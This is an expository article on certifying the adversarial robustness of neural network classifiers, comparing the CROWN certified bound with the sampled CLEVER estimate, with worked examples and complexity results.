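# Certified and estimated robustness bounds for neural networks: CROWN compared with CLEVER

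## What exact, certified and estimated bounds are

A neural network classifier assigns an input, such as an image, to one class from a fixed list. Even when a classifier does well on ordinary images, an attacker can often find a change, too small for a person to notice, that moves an image into a different class. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. The classifier's robustness at a given input is the size of the smallest change that alters the class. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives traffic-sign recognition in an autonomous car as a case where robustness matters. The requirement that small changes leave the class the same can also be stated mathematically, whereas correctness as a whole cannot, since nobody has a formula for, say, which pictures show a dog.

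*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced CLEVER, short for Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness, which estimates this distance by sampling the network's gradients near the input and extrapolating from them. Much the same group then introduced CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) as a way to prove that no change below a certain size can alter the class.

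CROWN is sound but incomplete, meaning that it never declares a non-robust input robust but can fail to recognise a robust one. Its lower bound always holds but can be far below the true distance, so the word "exact", which people sometimes use for CROWN, fits its guarantee but not its value. Zhang and colleagues claim only that CROWN's output is a certified lower bound, and they write of the CLEVER score that "it is not a certified lower bound".

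### Inputs, distances and margins

A network with K classes computes K scores, f₁(x) to f_K(x), and predicts the class with the highest score. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of biases. Every layer except the last then applies an activation function to each entry of the result, and each of these entries is called a neuron. Much verification work concerns the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative values with zero and is written max(y, 0). A ReLU network is piecewise linear, which means that across any set of inputs that make the same neurons positive, each score is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

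The p-norm measures the size of a change δ as (Σ|δᵢ|^p)^(1/p). With p = 1 this is the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates, with p = 2 it is Euclidean distance, and with p = ∞ it becomes the max norm, the largest absolute change to any single coordinate. A max-norm limit of 0.01 lets an attacker shift every pixel by 0.01, whereas a 1-norm limit of 0.01 applies to the sum of the absolute changes across all pixels. The perturbation ball of radius ε contains every input within distance ε of the original input x₀ in the chosen norm. For an input with two coordinates, the max-norm ball is a square.

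The norm used to measure input changes determines which norm to use for gradients. Within a p-norm ball of radius ε, a linear function with coefficients a can fall below its value at the center by at most ε times the q-norm of a, called the dual norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The dual of the max norm is the 1-norm, because an attacker who can change every coordinate by up to ε will move each one in the direction that lowers the function, so the absolute values of the coefficients add up. The 2-norm is its own dual. CLEVER applies the dual norm to the gradients it samples, and CROWN applies it to the coefficients of the linear functions that bound the network's output.

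Let c be the class that the network predicts at x₀. The margin over a rival class j is f_c(x) − f_j(x), and the prediction changes when one of these margins falls below zero. The minimum distortion, r₀, is the size of the smallest change to x₀ that changes the prediction. It is specific to one input, one network and one norm. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, also require every coordinate of the altered input to stay in the valid range of 0 to 1, while the CLEVER paper has no such condition. This condition can increase the minimum distortion but never reduce it, so a lower bound that holds without the condition also holds with it.

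Most verifiers check whether every margin stays positive throughout a ball of a given radius ε. Repeating the check at larger and smaller radii, by bisection, gives a distance.

### A network small enough to solve by hand

Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, illustrate CROWN on a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two ReLU neurons each, one output and no biases. The first weight matrix, W1, has rows (2, 1) and (−3, 4). The second, W2, has rows (4, −2) and (2, 1). The output weights, w3, are (−2, 1). The output f serves as the margin, so the network is robust as long as f stays positive. The original input x₀ is (0, 1), and the max norm measures changes to it.

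At x₀ the first-layer neurons receive 1 and 4, and the ReLUs leave both values unchanged. The second-layer neurons receive 4·1 − 2·4 = −4 and 2·1 + 4 = 6, which the ReLUs turn into 0 and 6. The output is therefore f(x₀) = −2·0 + 6 = 6.

Marzari and colleagues examine a ball of radius 2, in which f falls as low as −33, so the network is not robust there. The distance at which f first reaches zero takes a little more work. Write the altered input as (u, 1 + v), with u and v between −ε and ε. The first-layer neurons receive

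a₁ = 1 + 2u + v and a₂ = 4 − 3u + 4v.

While both are positive, the second-layer neurons receive

b₁ = −4 + 14u − 4v and b₂ = 6 + u + 6v.

For the radii that matter here, b₂ stays positive. If b₁ is negative, its neuron is off and f = 6 + u + 6v. If b₁ is positive, the neuron subtracts 2b₁ from that expression, so f = 14 − 27u + 14v. f is therefore always the smaller of the two expressions.

The dual norm now gives the worst case of each expression. The coefficients 1 and 6 have 1-norm 7, so 6 + u + 6v is at least 6 − 7ε. The coefficients −27 and 14 have 1-norm 41, so 14 − 27u + 14v is at least 14 − 41ε. The second bound reaches zero first, at ε = 14/41, or about 0.341. Beyond ε = 1/3, a₁ can turn negative in one corner of the square. Where it does, f equals a₂, which is still above 1.6 at radius 14/41, so f does not reach zero there. The minimum distortion is therefore 14/41, attained at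 the input (14/41, 27/41), where b₁ = 88/41, b₂ = 176/41 and f = −176/41 + 176/41 = 0.

### Four kinds of number

The literature reports four kinds of number for a distance like this one, often in neighbouring columns of the same table.

| Kind of number | Position relative to r₀ | What supports it | Value on the example network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact distance | equal to it | a calculation that settles every case in the ball | 14/41 ≈ 0.341 |
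| Certified bound | never above it | a proof that covers the whole ball | 14/65 ≈ 0.215, by interval arithmetic |
| Attack distortion | never below it | one input that changes the class | 14/27 ≈ 0.519, by moving one coordinate |
| Estimated bound | on either side | a sample and an assumption | 0.35, by random testing |

The certified value in the table comes from interval arithmetic, which is about the simplest proof available. It computes a lowest and a highest possible value for each neuron and ignores that the neurons share inputs. Within radius ε, a₁ lies between 1 − 3ε and 1 + 3ε, and a₂ between 4 − 7ε and 4 + 7ε. Hence b₁ is at most 4(1 + 3ε) − 2(4 − 7ε) = −4 + 26ε, b₂ is at least 6 − 13ε, and once b₁ can be positive, f is at least 14 − 65ε. This stays positive up to ε = 14/65, which is a valid bound but 37% below the exact value. Part of the gap arises because the bound on b₁ combines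 the highest a₁ with the lowest a₂, although no single input produces both. CROWN's linear relaxation, which encloses each activation between two straight lines, keeps more of the dependence between neurons and usually gives a tighter bound. Zero is also a certified bound for any network, so a method's quality depends on how close its bound is to the exact value. In a companion paper, *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) therefore ask for a bound that is certified, non-trivial, reasonably close to r₀ and reasonably fast to compute.

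An attack gives an upper bound on r₀. If an attacker moves only the first coordinate of x₀, then f = 14 − 27u, which reaches zero at u = 14/27, so r₀ cannot exceed 0.519. Anyone can check this by running the network on the altered input. Real attacks follow gradients and find much smaller distances, but Scionis and colleagues point out that every distance an attack returns is still an upper bound on the true minimum. Running many attacks and keeping the smallest distance tightens the bound. If that distance is large, the network may be robust or the attacks may be weak, and we can't tell which from the distance alone. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly notes that a failed attack may have missed a better perturbation.

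An estimated bound is supported by neither a proof nor an adversarial example. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 random points from the ball of radius 0.35 around x₀ and looks for a negative output. Negative outputs do exist there, but only in a small region in one corner that holds about one point in 3,000. Roughly seven times in ten, the tester finds none and may report 0.35 as safe, although it is above the true distance. CLEVER has a much better justification. It aims for a lower bound that a theorem would guarantee if the steepest slope of the margin near x₀ were known. But CLEVER estimates that slope from a sample, so the theorem no longer guarantees the bound.

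The exact distance r₀ lies between a certified bound and an attack distortion, which are 0.215 and 0.519 on the example network. If the two are equal, r₀ is known exactly. An estimated bound cannot serve as either end of the interval.

### Sound and complete verifiers

Soundness and completeness describe verifiers, the programs that return yes or no at a fixed radius. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) defines an algorithm as sound if it never certifies a false property, and as complete if it can always recognise a true one. A program that always returned "unknown" would therefore be sound. The interval calculation above is sound but incomplete. At radius 0.3 its lower limit for f is 14 − 19.5 = −5.5, which is too low to prove the network robust, although the true minimum there is 14 − 12.3 = 1.7 and the network is robust.

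*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) distinguishes complete from incomplete verifiers using the worst-case margin, the lowest value that the margin takes anywhere in the ball. A complete verifier determines whether this value is positive. An incomplete verifier computes a lower bound on it, which takes less computation. If the bound is positive, the true value is too and the network is certified robust in the ball, but if the bound is negative, the network may or may not be robust. CROWN is an incomplete verifier. α,β-CROWN, which adds a branch-and-bound search to settle the undecided cases, can be complete, and the similar names may partly explain why CROWN is sometimes loosely called exact.

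VNN-COMP, the annual competition for these tools, penalises wrong answers but not inconclusive ones. Under the 2025 rules, a tool earns 10 points for proving a property or finding a valid counterexample, scores nothing for a timeout or an "unknown", and loses 150 points for a wrong answer (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). A tool that declared an input robust whenever its CLEVER score exceeded ε would risk that penalty.

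### Why exact answers are expensive

The hand calculation was short because, up to radius 14/41, only two of the four neurons (the first in each layer) can switch between on and off. A neuron is unstable if its input can take either sign within the ball. Each additional unstable neuron can double the number of on/off patterns that an exact method has to consider.

No known method avoids this growth in general. Deciding whether some input in a given set drives a ReLU network to a forbidden output is NP-complete, so it is among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Unless P = NP, which few researchers expect, no algorithm solves all such problems in polynomial time. Katz and colleagues announced the result in 2017 with their solver Reluplex. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found flaws in both halves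 of the proof and repaired them.

Sälzer and Lange's repair also shows that the difficulty lies in finding the right on/off pattern of the ReLU neurons. Their proof checks this pattern instead of the adversarial input itself, because nobody had shown that such an input can always be written with a manageable number of digits. Once the pattern is fixed, only linear equations and inequalities remain, and standard methods solve those in polynomial time. The problem is therefore tractable for networks with a bounded number of ReLU neurons, however many inputs they have. To prove hardness, they encode a logical formula as a network so that an input of the required kind exists exactly when the formula has a solution, and they show that the problem remains hard for networks with a single layer and a single output. The complementary question, whether every input in the set is safe, is coNP-complete,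 and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves this even for ReLU networks four neurons wide.

Weng and colleagues prove in the companion paper that, unless P = NP, no efficient method is always nearly right for the 1-norm. If a verifier guarantees a radius r, its approximation ratio is r₀/r, and under the same assumption no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a ratio of (1 − o(1)) ln n for networks with n neurons. The proof uses the set-cover problem, which is to find the fewest sets that together contain every element of a list. In the simplest version, each set becomes an input that is 0 or 1, each element becomes a hidden neuron, and the output turns positive only when the chosen sets cover everything. Starting from all zeros, each chosen set adds 1 to the 1-norm of the change, so the size of the smallest adversarial change equals the number of sets in the smallest cover. Earlier work had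 shown that no efficient algorithm approximates set cover within that ratio unless P = NP.

CROWN runs in polynomial time, so the theorem applies to it. Unless P = NP, there are networks on which its 1-norm bound is off from r₀ by a factor of about ln n or more, and no polynomial-time refinement can eliminate all such cases. The theorem covers only the worst case in the 1-norm, so how close CROWN comes to r₀ on trained networks has to be measured.

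Exact verification can take a long time even when a network has few inputs. The naive method lists every flat piece of the network, and there can be on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) of them for ℓ layers, d inputs and n neurons per hidden layer. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that this method is essentially the best possible in the worst case, under the standard assumption that certain logic problems take exponential time.

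In 2018, exact bounds took far longer to compute than certified ones. Zhang and colleagues report that Reluplex could need several hours to find the minimum distortion for one input to a network of 300 neurons, while CROWN computed a certified bound for a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. Exact solvers have improved considerably since then, but according to *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), they often still cannot solve hard instances within a reasonable computing budget.

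An exact version of CLEVER would also be hard to compute. CLEVER depends on the margin's Lipschitz constant, which is its steepest slope. Froese and colleagues show that computing this constant over the whole input space is NP-hard for ReLU networks, and that even approximating it is NP-hard for three or more layers. CLEVER estimates the steepest slope within a ball around the input by sampling, which is fast enough for large image classifiers but does not prove that the resulting bound holds.

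## How CLEVER estimates a bound from sampled gradients

CLEVER divides the network's margin over a rival class by the maximum rate at which that margin can fall as the input changes. If the margin starts at 6 and can fall by at most 2 per unit of change to the input, no change smaller than 3 can bring it to zero. Computing the starting margin takes one run of the network. The maximum rate is much harder to find, and most of the method is devoted to estimating it.

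### The margin-over-Lipschitz theorem

Write g for the margin over one rival class j. A number L is a Lipschitz constant of g on a region if

|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖_p

for every pair of points x and y in the region. The smallest such number on a ball around x₀ is the local Lipschitz constant. When g is differentiable, it equals the largest q-norm that the gradient of g reaches anywhere in the ball, where q is the exponent of the dual norm. To see why, move in a straight line from y to x. By the mean value theorem, the total change in g equals the gradient at some point on the line multiplied by x − y. Hölder's inequality limits that product to the q-norm of the gradient times the p-norm of x − y. A ball has no dents, so the line never leaves it.

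Now set y = x₀ and x = x₀ + δ. The inequality gives

g(x₀ + δ) ≥ g(x₀) − L‖δ‖_p,

and the right-hand side stays positive as long as ‖δ‖_p is below g(x₀)/L. Since L describes g only within the ball of radius R, the conclusion holds only there, and the theorem reads: no change smaller than min(g(x₀)/L, R) can lift class j above class c. Repeating this for every rival class and keeping the smallest result gives a lower bound on the minimum distortion r₀.

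In the CLEVER paper, Weng and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a one-dimensional input. On a plot of the margin g against the input, two lines with slopes L and −L pass through the point (x₀, g(x₀)). They form a double cone, open to the left and right, and the graph of g has to stay inside it. The lower edge of the cone reaches zero at distance g(x₀)/L from x₀, so the graph cannot reach zero any closer than that, though it may do so farther away or never.

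Hein and Andriushchenko had proved the same bound in 2017 for networks with continuously differentiable outputs. They could write L as a formula only for a network with one hidden layer and a smooth activation called softplus. The CLEVER paper's proof is shorter and also covers ReLU networks, whose outputs have no gradient at the kinks where a neuron switches on or off. At a kink, the proof replaces the norm of the gradient with the steepest one-sided slope in any direction. A ReLU network has finitely many kinks along a straight line between two inputs, because its neurons have finitely many on/off patterns. The usual argument works on each stretch between two kinks, and adding up the stretches gives the same inequality for the whole line. In practice, the kinks hardly matter to a sampling method, since a random point lands on one with probability zero.

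The theorem guarantees the bound only if L is at least the true local Lipschitz constant. An overestimate makes the cone steeper than necessary and the bound smaller, but the bound still holds. If L is too small, the graph of g can leave the cone, and the network may change its prediction at a distance within the computed bound.

### Upper bounds on the slope

One could therefore look for a value of L that is provably large enough. The easiest to compute is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. In the max norm, the Lipschitz constant of a weight matrix is its largest row sum of absolute values. For the example network from the previous section, that is 7 for W1, 6 for W2 and 3 for the output weights, and the ReLUs contribute a factor of 1. The product is 126, so 6/126, or about 0.048, is a certified bound. But the network's steepest slope is only 41, so the product overstates it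 about threefold, and the overestimate is usually much larger for deeper networks.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) surveys methods for computing better upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant. LipSDP bounds the constant by semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices. LipMIP computes it exactly for ReLU networks on bounded regions, in the 1-norm and the max norm, using an integer-programming solver to handle the on/off choices. Both give much stronger guarantees than CLEVER but need far more computation. Exact computation is NP-complete even for the local constant, according to *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025). *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computes provable upper bounds on the local constant for balls with radii from 1/2 down to 1/256, and finds that they track how often attacks succeed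 at the same radii. Putting any of these upper bounds into the theorem gives a certified bound.

In 2018, nothing of this kind was practical for a large image classifier, so CLEVER samples gradients instead. Luo and colleagues judge that it scales well and often gives tight estimates, but does not certify them.

### Extrapolating from a sample to the maximum

Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, also gives the gradient of the margin at any single input with little computation. A tester could evaluate this gradient at many random points in the ball and take the largest norm as L. However, the largest norm in a sample can't exceed the true maximum and will usually be smaller. Underestimating L makes the robustness bound too large, and the tester doesn't know by how much.

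Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in samples, offers a correction. Its central result is the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem. Take n independent draws from some distribution and record the largest. Suppose that, after suitable shifting and rescaling, the distribution of this maximum settles down to a limit as n grows, and that the limit is not just a single point. Then the limit belongs to one of three families, whatever distribution the draws came from. The Gumbel and Fréchet families both extend upward without end, and the Fréchet family gives much more weight to very large values. The reverse Weibull family stops at a finite value a, called its right end-point, and the probability that the maximum is at most y is

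exp(−((a − y)/b)^c) for y below a, and 1 from a onward.

Here b sets the spread of the maxima and c, the shape, describes how they thin out toward the end-point.

Gradient norms in a ball cannot exceed the local Lipschitz constant L, so their distribution has a finite upper endpoint. Weng and colleagues therefore choose the reverse Weibull family and take its endpoint as L. This choice is plausible, but a finite endpoint does not guarantee that the maxima follow that family. Some distributions with a finite endpoint thin out so fast near it that their maxima follow the Gumbel family instead, and for others the maxima have no limiting distribution of the required kind.

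The fit is meant to estimate how far L lies above the largest sampled gradient norms. Suppose that a random point has a gradient norm within s of L with probability (s/L)^c. Then the probability that all n norms in a batch lie below L − s is (1 − (s/L)^c)^n, which for large n is close to exp(−n(s/L)^c). This is a reverse Weibull distribution with end-point L, shape c and spread L·n^(−1/c), and the spread is also roughly how far a typical maximum falls short of L. With n = 1,024 and c = 1, the shortfall is only about 0.1% of L, so the correction hardly matters. With c = 10, it is half of L. Even the largest of 512,000 norms would then fall about 27% short, and dividing the margin by that norm would overstate the safe distance by more than a third. However, the maxima of several batches give information about c, and from c and the spread one can work out how far above the observed values the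 end-point should lie.

### The algorithm and its cost

For one input x₀, predicted class c and rival class j, CLEVER proceeds as follows:

1. Draw N_s points uniformly at random from the ball of radius R around x₀.
2. Compute the gradient of g at each point by backpropagation and take its q-norm.
3. Keep only the largest of these N_s norms.
4. Repeat this for N_b batches, which leaves N_b maxima.
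5. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima by maximum likelihood, that is, choose the values of a, b and c that make the observed maxima most probable.
6. Return min(g(x₀)/a, R).

The result is the targeted CLEVER score for class j. The untargeted score is the smallest targeted score over all rival classes. The score uses only one of the three fitted parameters, the end-point a.

Weng and colleagues set N_b = 500, N_s = 1,024 and R = 5 throughout, so they sample 512,000 gradients for each input and target class. On one GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card, a batch of 1,024 took 2.9 seconds for MobileNet, 5.0 seconds for ResNet-50 and 8.9 seconds for Inception-v3. All three are classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. At those speeds, 500 batches take about 24, 42 and 74 minutes. An untargeted score on ImageNet requires 500 batches for each of the 999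 other classes, or about 29 days per image for ResNet-50. Weng and colleagues report untargeted scores only for data sets with ten classes.

When the team tried 50, 100, 250 and 500 batches, 50 or 100 usually gave nearly the same score as 500, and using fewer batches cut the computing time for ResNet-50 to between four and eight minutes per target. They suggest starting with a small number of batches and doubling it until the score stops changing. This checks that the estimate is stable, but the score would be just as stable if every sample missed a small, steep region.

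### The example network and the choice of R

On the network with two inputs from the previous section, every step can be followed by hand. The margin at x₀ is 6, and the 1-norm measures gradients. The network has only five different gradients. In the ball of radius 2, a square with sides of length 4, they occur in these proportions:

| First layer (a₁, a₂) | First neuron of second layer (b₁) | Gradient | 1-norm | Share of the ball |
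|---|---|---|---|---|
| both on | off | (1, 6) | 7 | 22% |
| both on | on | (−27, 14) | 41 | 20% |
| only a₁ on | on | (−12, −6) | 18 | 20% |
| only a₂ on | off | (−3, 4) | 7 | 32% |
| both off | off | (0, 0) | 0 | 6% |

About one random point in five has the largest norm, 41, so a batch of 1,024 points is practically certain to contain one. All 500 batch maxima are then 41. Identical values can't be used to fit the shape of a distribution, but the end-point is plainly 41. The score is 6/41, or about 0.146.

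This is a valid lower bound, because 41 happens to be the true constant, but it is a poor one. The score is three sevenths of the exact distance, 14/41, and even interval arithmetic gave a larger certified bound of 0.215. The looseness comes from the theorem rather than the sampling, since the theorem gives 0.146 even with the exact L. The cone descends at a rate of 41 from the start, while the margin falls at a rate of at most 7 close to x₀ and at 41 only after b₁ has turned positive.

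A smaller ball avoids this. The neuron b₁ receives −4 + 14u − 4v, which is at most −4 + 18ε within radius ε, so its input cannot be positive unless ε exceeds 2/9. If R = 2/9, the gradient is (1, 6) everywhere in the ball and L is 7. The quotient 6/7, about 0.857, exceeds R, so the score is capped at 2/9, or about 0.222. This bound is also valid, and it is better than the one from interval arithmetic. If R increases slightly to 0.3, the steep gradient occurs in about 5% of the square, so sampling finds it easily and the score drops back to 0.146.

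The score cannot exceed R, but increasing R can lower the score by including steeper slopes that are irrelevant to nearby adversarial examples. With the true Lipschitz constant, every R gives a valid bound, so one could try many radii and keep the largest bound. On the example network, the largest bound the theorem gives for any R is 0.222, about 65% of the exact distance.

The original experiments fixed R at 5, which seems large. Pixel values in those experiments span a range of 1, so a max-norm ball of radius 5 consists almost entirely of points that are not images. Images in CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, have 3,072 coordinates, and in so many dimensions nearly all the volume of a 2-norm ball lies close to its surface. All but about one in 25 trillion uniformly drawn points are more than 4.95 away from x₀. Attacks on one of the CIFAR networks found adversarial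 examples at an average distance of 0.195, but almost no samples fall that close to the image. The slopes farther away may be steeper or gentler than those near the image, depending on the network.

### The original experiments

Weng and colleagues computed scores for eleven networks. Four classified CIFAR-10 images, and four classified 784-pixel handwritten digits from MNIST. Each group of four included a network with a single hidden layer, a seven-layer convolutional network, and two versions of the convolutional network with different defences against adversarial examples. One defence, defensive distillation, retrains the network on its own output probabilities, and the other caps the output of the ReLU. The remaining three networks were ResNet-50, Inception-v3 and MobileNet, whose inputs have 150,528 coordinates. According to the paper, no earlier attack-independent robustness measure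 could handle networks of that size.

The targeted experiments used 500 test images each for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 100 for ImageNet. Each image had three target classes: the network's second most likely class, its least likely class, and a random class. The experiments skipped misclassified images.

To check the choice of distribution, they applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the maxima for each image. The test measures the largest gap between the observed and fitted cumulative distributions and checks whether chance could explain it. At the usual 5% level, it did not reject the reverse Weibull distribution for at least 98% of the images on ten of the eleven networks. The exception was the MNIST network with the bounded ReLU, where the figure fell as low as 93.3% for one choice of norm and target. These results are slightly weaker evidence than they appear, because the curve was fitted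 to the same maxima used to test it, which makes a pass more likely.

The main comparison was with two attacks, Carlini–Wagner and I-FGSM. Carlini–Wagner uses numerical optimisation to search for the smallest perturbation that changes the class, and I-FGSM takes repeated small steps in a direction set by the signs of the gradient. The table gives untargeted averages over 100 images and, for each norm, lists the attack that found the shorter distances.

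| Network | Carlini–Wagner, 2-norm | CLEVER, 2-norm | I-FGSM, max norm | CLEVER, max norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 1.113 | 0.819 | 0.178 | 0.041 |
| MNIST, seven layers | 1.500 | 0.721 | 0.288 | 0.057 |
| MNIST, distilled | 1.548 | 0.865 | 0.283 | 0.063 |
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | 1.337 | 0.833 | 0.285 | 0.065 |
| CIFAR, one hidden layer | 0.253 | 0.219 | 0.016 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR, seven layers | 0.195 | 0.072 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
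| CIFAR, distilled | 0.285 | 0.130 | 0.024 | 0.004 |
| CIFAR, bounded ReLU | 0.159 | 0.045 | 0.013 | 0.001 |

Every average score is below the corresponding attack distance, as a lower bound should be, but on some individual ImageNet images the score exceeded the attack distance. The scores are 28% to 87% of the attack distances in the 2-norm but only 8% to 31% in the max norm, possibly in part because the max-norm ball is very large. The ImageNet scores resemble the 2-norm results. For ResNet-50 with the runner-up class as target, the average score was 0.134 and the average Carlini–Wagner distance was 0.212.

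The paper concludes that CLEVER scores and attack distances rank networks by robustness in the same order. This holds for CIFAR-10, where distillation raised both the scores and the attack distances, and the bounded ReLU lowered both. The MNIST results are more mixed. The bounded ReLU raised the 2-norm score by 16% but lowered the attack distance by 11%. With the least likely class as target, it nearly tripled the max-norm score, from 0.090 to 0.257, while the distance that I-FGSM found fell from 0.313 to 0.276. An attack distance is only an upper bound on r₀, so these figures don't prove the scores wrong. But the MNIST network with the bounded ReLU also had the most failed fit tests and was the one whose score kept changing as the number of batches grew, so its scores deserve less trust than the others.

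Weng and colleagues also compared CLEVER with an older estimator. In 1996, Wood and Zhang used extreme value theory to estimate Lipschitz constants for functions of a single variable. Their method draws pairs of points, computes the slope between the points in each pair and fits a distribution to the largest slopes. It failed badly on image classifiers, giving distances larger than those at which attacks found adversarial examples. On the seven-layer CIFAR network with the least likely class as target, it estimated an average max-norm distance of 0.153, while I-FGSM found adversarial examples at an average of 0.033 and CLEVER estimated 0.005. On the MNIST network with the bounded ReLU, it estimated a 2-norm distance of 52, compared with 2.3 for the Carlini–Wagner attack.

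High dimension probably explains most of this failure. The slope between two points measures how fast the function changes in the direction from one to the other, and in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient. Nearly all sampled slopes are therefore far smaller than the steepest one. A function of one variable avoids this problem because there is only one line to move along. CLEVER computes the gradient itself, which gives the steepest slope at each sampled point, so it only has to search over points, not directions.

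### Second-order CLEVER

The theorem assumes that the margin falls at the steepest slope in the ball all the way from x₀, which is why its bound was so conservative on the example network. *On Extensions of CLEVER*, an October 2018 follow-up by Weng, Zhang and colleagues, uses the actual slope at x₀ and then bounds how quickly it can change. This requires the margin to be twice differentiable, so it works for smooth activations such as tanh, sigmoid and softplus but not for ReLU.

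For such a network, a second-order expansion gives

g(x₀ + δ) = g(x₀) + ∇g(x₀)·δ + ½ δᵀH δ,

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of g at some point between x₀ and x₀ + δ. Let γ be the margin at x₀, b the q-norm of the gradient at x₀, and a the largest norm of the Hessian anywhere in the ball. (The letters a and b no longer refer to the Weibull distribution.) In the worst case both correction terms pull the margin down, so

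g(x₀ + δ) ≥ γ − b‖δ‖ − ½a‖δ‖².

The straight edge of the cone has become a parabola, which starts at the true slope and steepens with distance. Solving for the point where it reaches zero gives the new bound,

min((−b + √(b² + 2aγ))/a, R).

As *a* shrinks toward zero, the first term approaches γ/*b*, the exact distance for a linear function. The published theorem defines *b* with the *p*-norm, but its proof requires the dual norm. The experiments use only the 2-norm, which is its own dual.

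One run of backpropagation gives b exactly. The procedure for estimating a is the same as before, except that it uses the norm of the Hessian at each sampled point. In the 2-norm, this is the largest absolute eigenvalue, which power iteration finds by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the Hessian, so each sample takes several times as much computation as a gradient. Like the original score, the new score can be too large, because the sample may miss the most strongly curved region and make the estimate of a too small.

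Weng and colleagues tested both versions on a seven-layer tanh network for CIFAR-10, with 100 batches of 200 points. Neither version was consistently better. With the runner-up class as target, the second-order score was larger for 82% of the images, by an average of 58%. With a random target, it was larger for only 24%. The average scores for random targets were 0.049 for the original version and 0.036 for the second-order one, while the Carlini–Wagner attack needed an average distance of 0.264. Taking the larger of the two scores for each image would be safe if L and a were the true maxima, but with sampled estimates it would also favor whichever version had underestimated its constant.

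## How CROWN proves a bound with linear relaxations

CROWN finds a linear function of the input that is a lower bound on the margin everywhere in the perturbation ball. The dual norm gives the minimum of this function over the ball, and if that minimum is positive, no input in the ball changes the class. The activation functions are the only nonlinear part of the network, so CROWN encloses each one between two straight lines, called a linear relaxation, and chooses the line that keeps the bound valid.

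CROWN bounds the margin g, which is the predicted class's score minus the score of one rival class j. Because the last layer is linear, subtracting the weights for class j from those for the predicted class makes g the network's only output. This gives a better bound than treating the two scores separately, since each score could then take its worst value at a different input. Weng and colleagues already do this in Fast-Lin, the direct predecessor of CROWN, which they introduced in the companion paper.

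### A range for every hidden neuron

Two lines can enclose an activation function closely only over a limited range. CROWN therefore needs a lower bound l and an upper bound h on the input to each hidden neuron while the network's input stays in the ball. The range from l to h may be wider than necessary, which makes the lines fit less tightly, but it must include every value the neuron's input can take.

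A first-layer neuron receives w·x + b, and the exact range of this value is w·x₀ + b plus or minus ε times the q-norm of w. For later layers, one way of finding the range takes less computation and another is more accurate.

Interval bound propagation, the interval arithmetic used earlier on the example network, computes bounds with little computation. Suppose the outputs of one layer lie within a half-width r of a center c, where r and c are vectors with one entry per neuron. The inputs to the next layer then lie within |W|r of Wc + b, where W contains the weights, |W| their absolute values, and b the biases. An increasing activation function maps the two ends of each interval to the ends of the new one. *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019) reports that this takes as much computation as two forward passes through the network. The intervals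 usually widen quickly from layer to layer. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) acknowledge that the bounds can be quite weak for general networks, but they show that a network can be trained to make them tight.

Zhang and colleagues use the more accurate method, which treats each hidden neuron as the output and applies CROWN to the part of the network before it. The ranges for layer 1 are then used to compute those for layer 2, and so on up to the margin. Current software combines interval propagation with this method. One example is Luna, a C++ implementation that LeCates and Wu (2026) describe in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*. It starts with an interval pass and then tightens the ranges with CROWN, skipping layers where that would gain nothing. Luna also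 offers a faster variant, CROWN-IBP, which keeps the interval ranges for all hidden neurons and uses CROWN only for the output.

Even exact ranges lose information, because they describe each neuron separately and so allow combinations of values that no input produces. This matters most in the 2-norm, where a box drawn around an n-dimensional ball has corners √n times as far from the center as the ball's surface, or about 55 times as far for the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR image. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recovers some of the loss by also tracking the joint shape of the values in each layer.

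### Two lines around each ReLU

If l is at least 0, the ReLU always passes its input through unchanged, and if h is at most 0, it always outputs 0. Neurons of both kinds are stable, and CROWN represents them exactly.

An unstable neuron has l < 0 < h. Its upper line is the chord that joins the two ends of the graph, from (l, 0) to (h, h):

max(y, 0) ≤ h(y − l)/(h − l).

This holds because the ReLU bends upward, so its graph never rises above a chord. The lower line passes through the origin:

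max(y, 0) ≥ αy, for any slope α from 0 to 1.

For any slope α between 0 and 1, the line αy is a valid lower bound on ReLU(y), because αy is at most y when y is positive and at most 0 when y is negative. The choice of α affects only how tight the final bound is.

Fast-Lin sets α = h/(h − l), which makes the lower line parallel to the chord. CROWN's adaptive rule sets α = 1 if h is at least |l| and α = 0 otherwise. The aim is to minimise the area between the two lines over the range, which is

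½(h − l)(α|l| + (1 − α)h).

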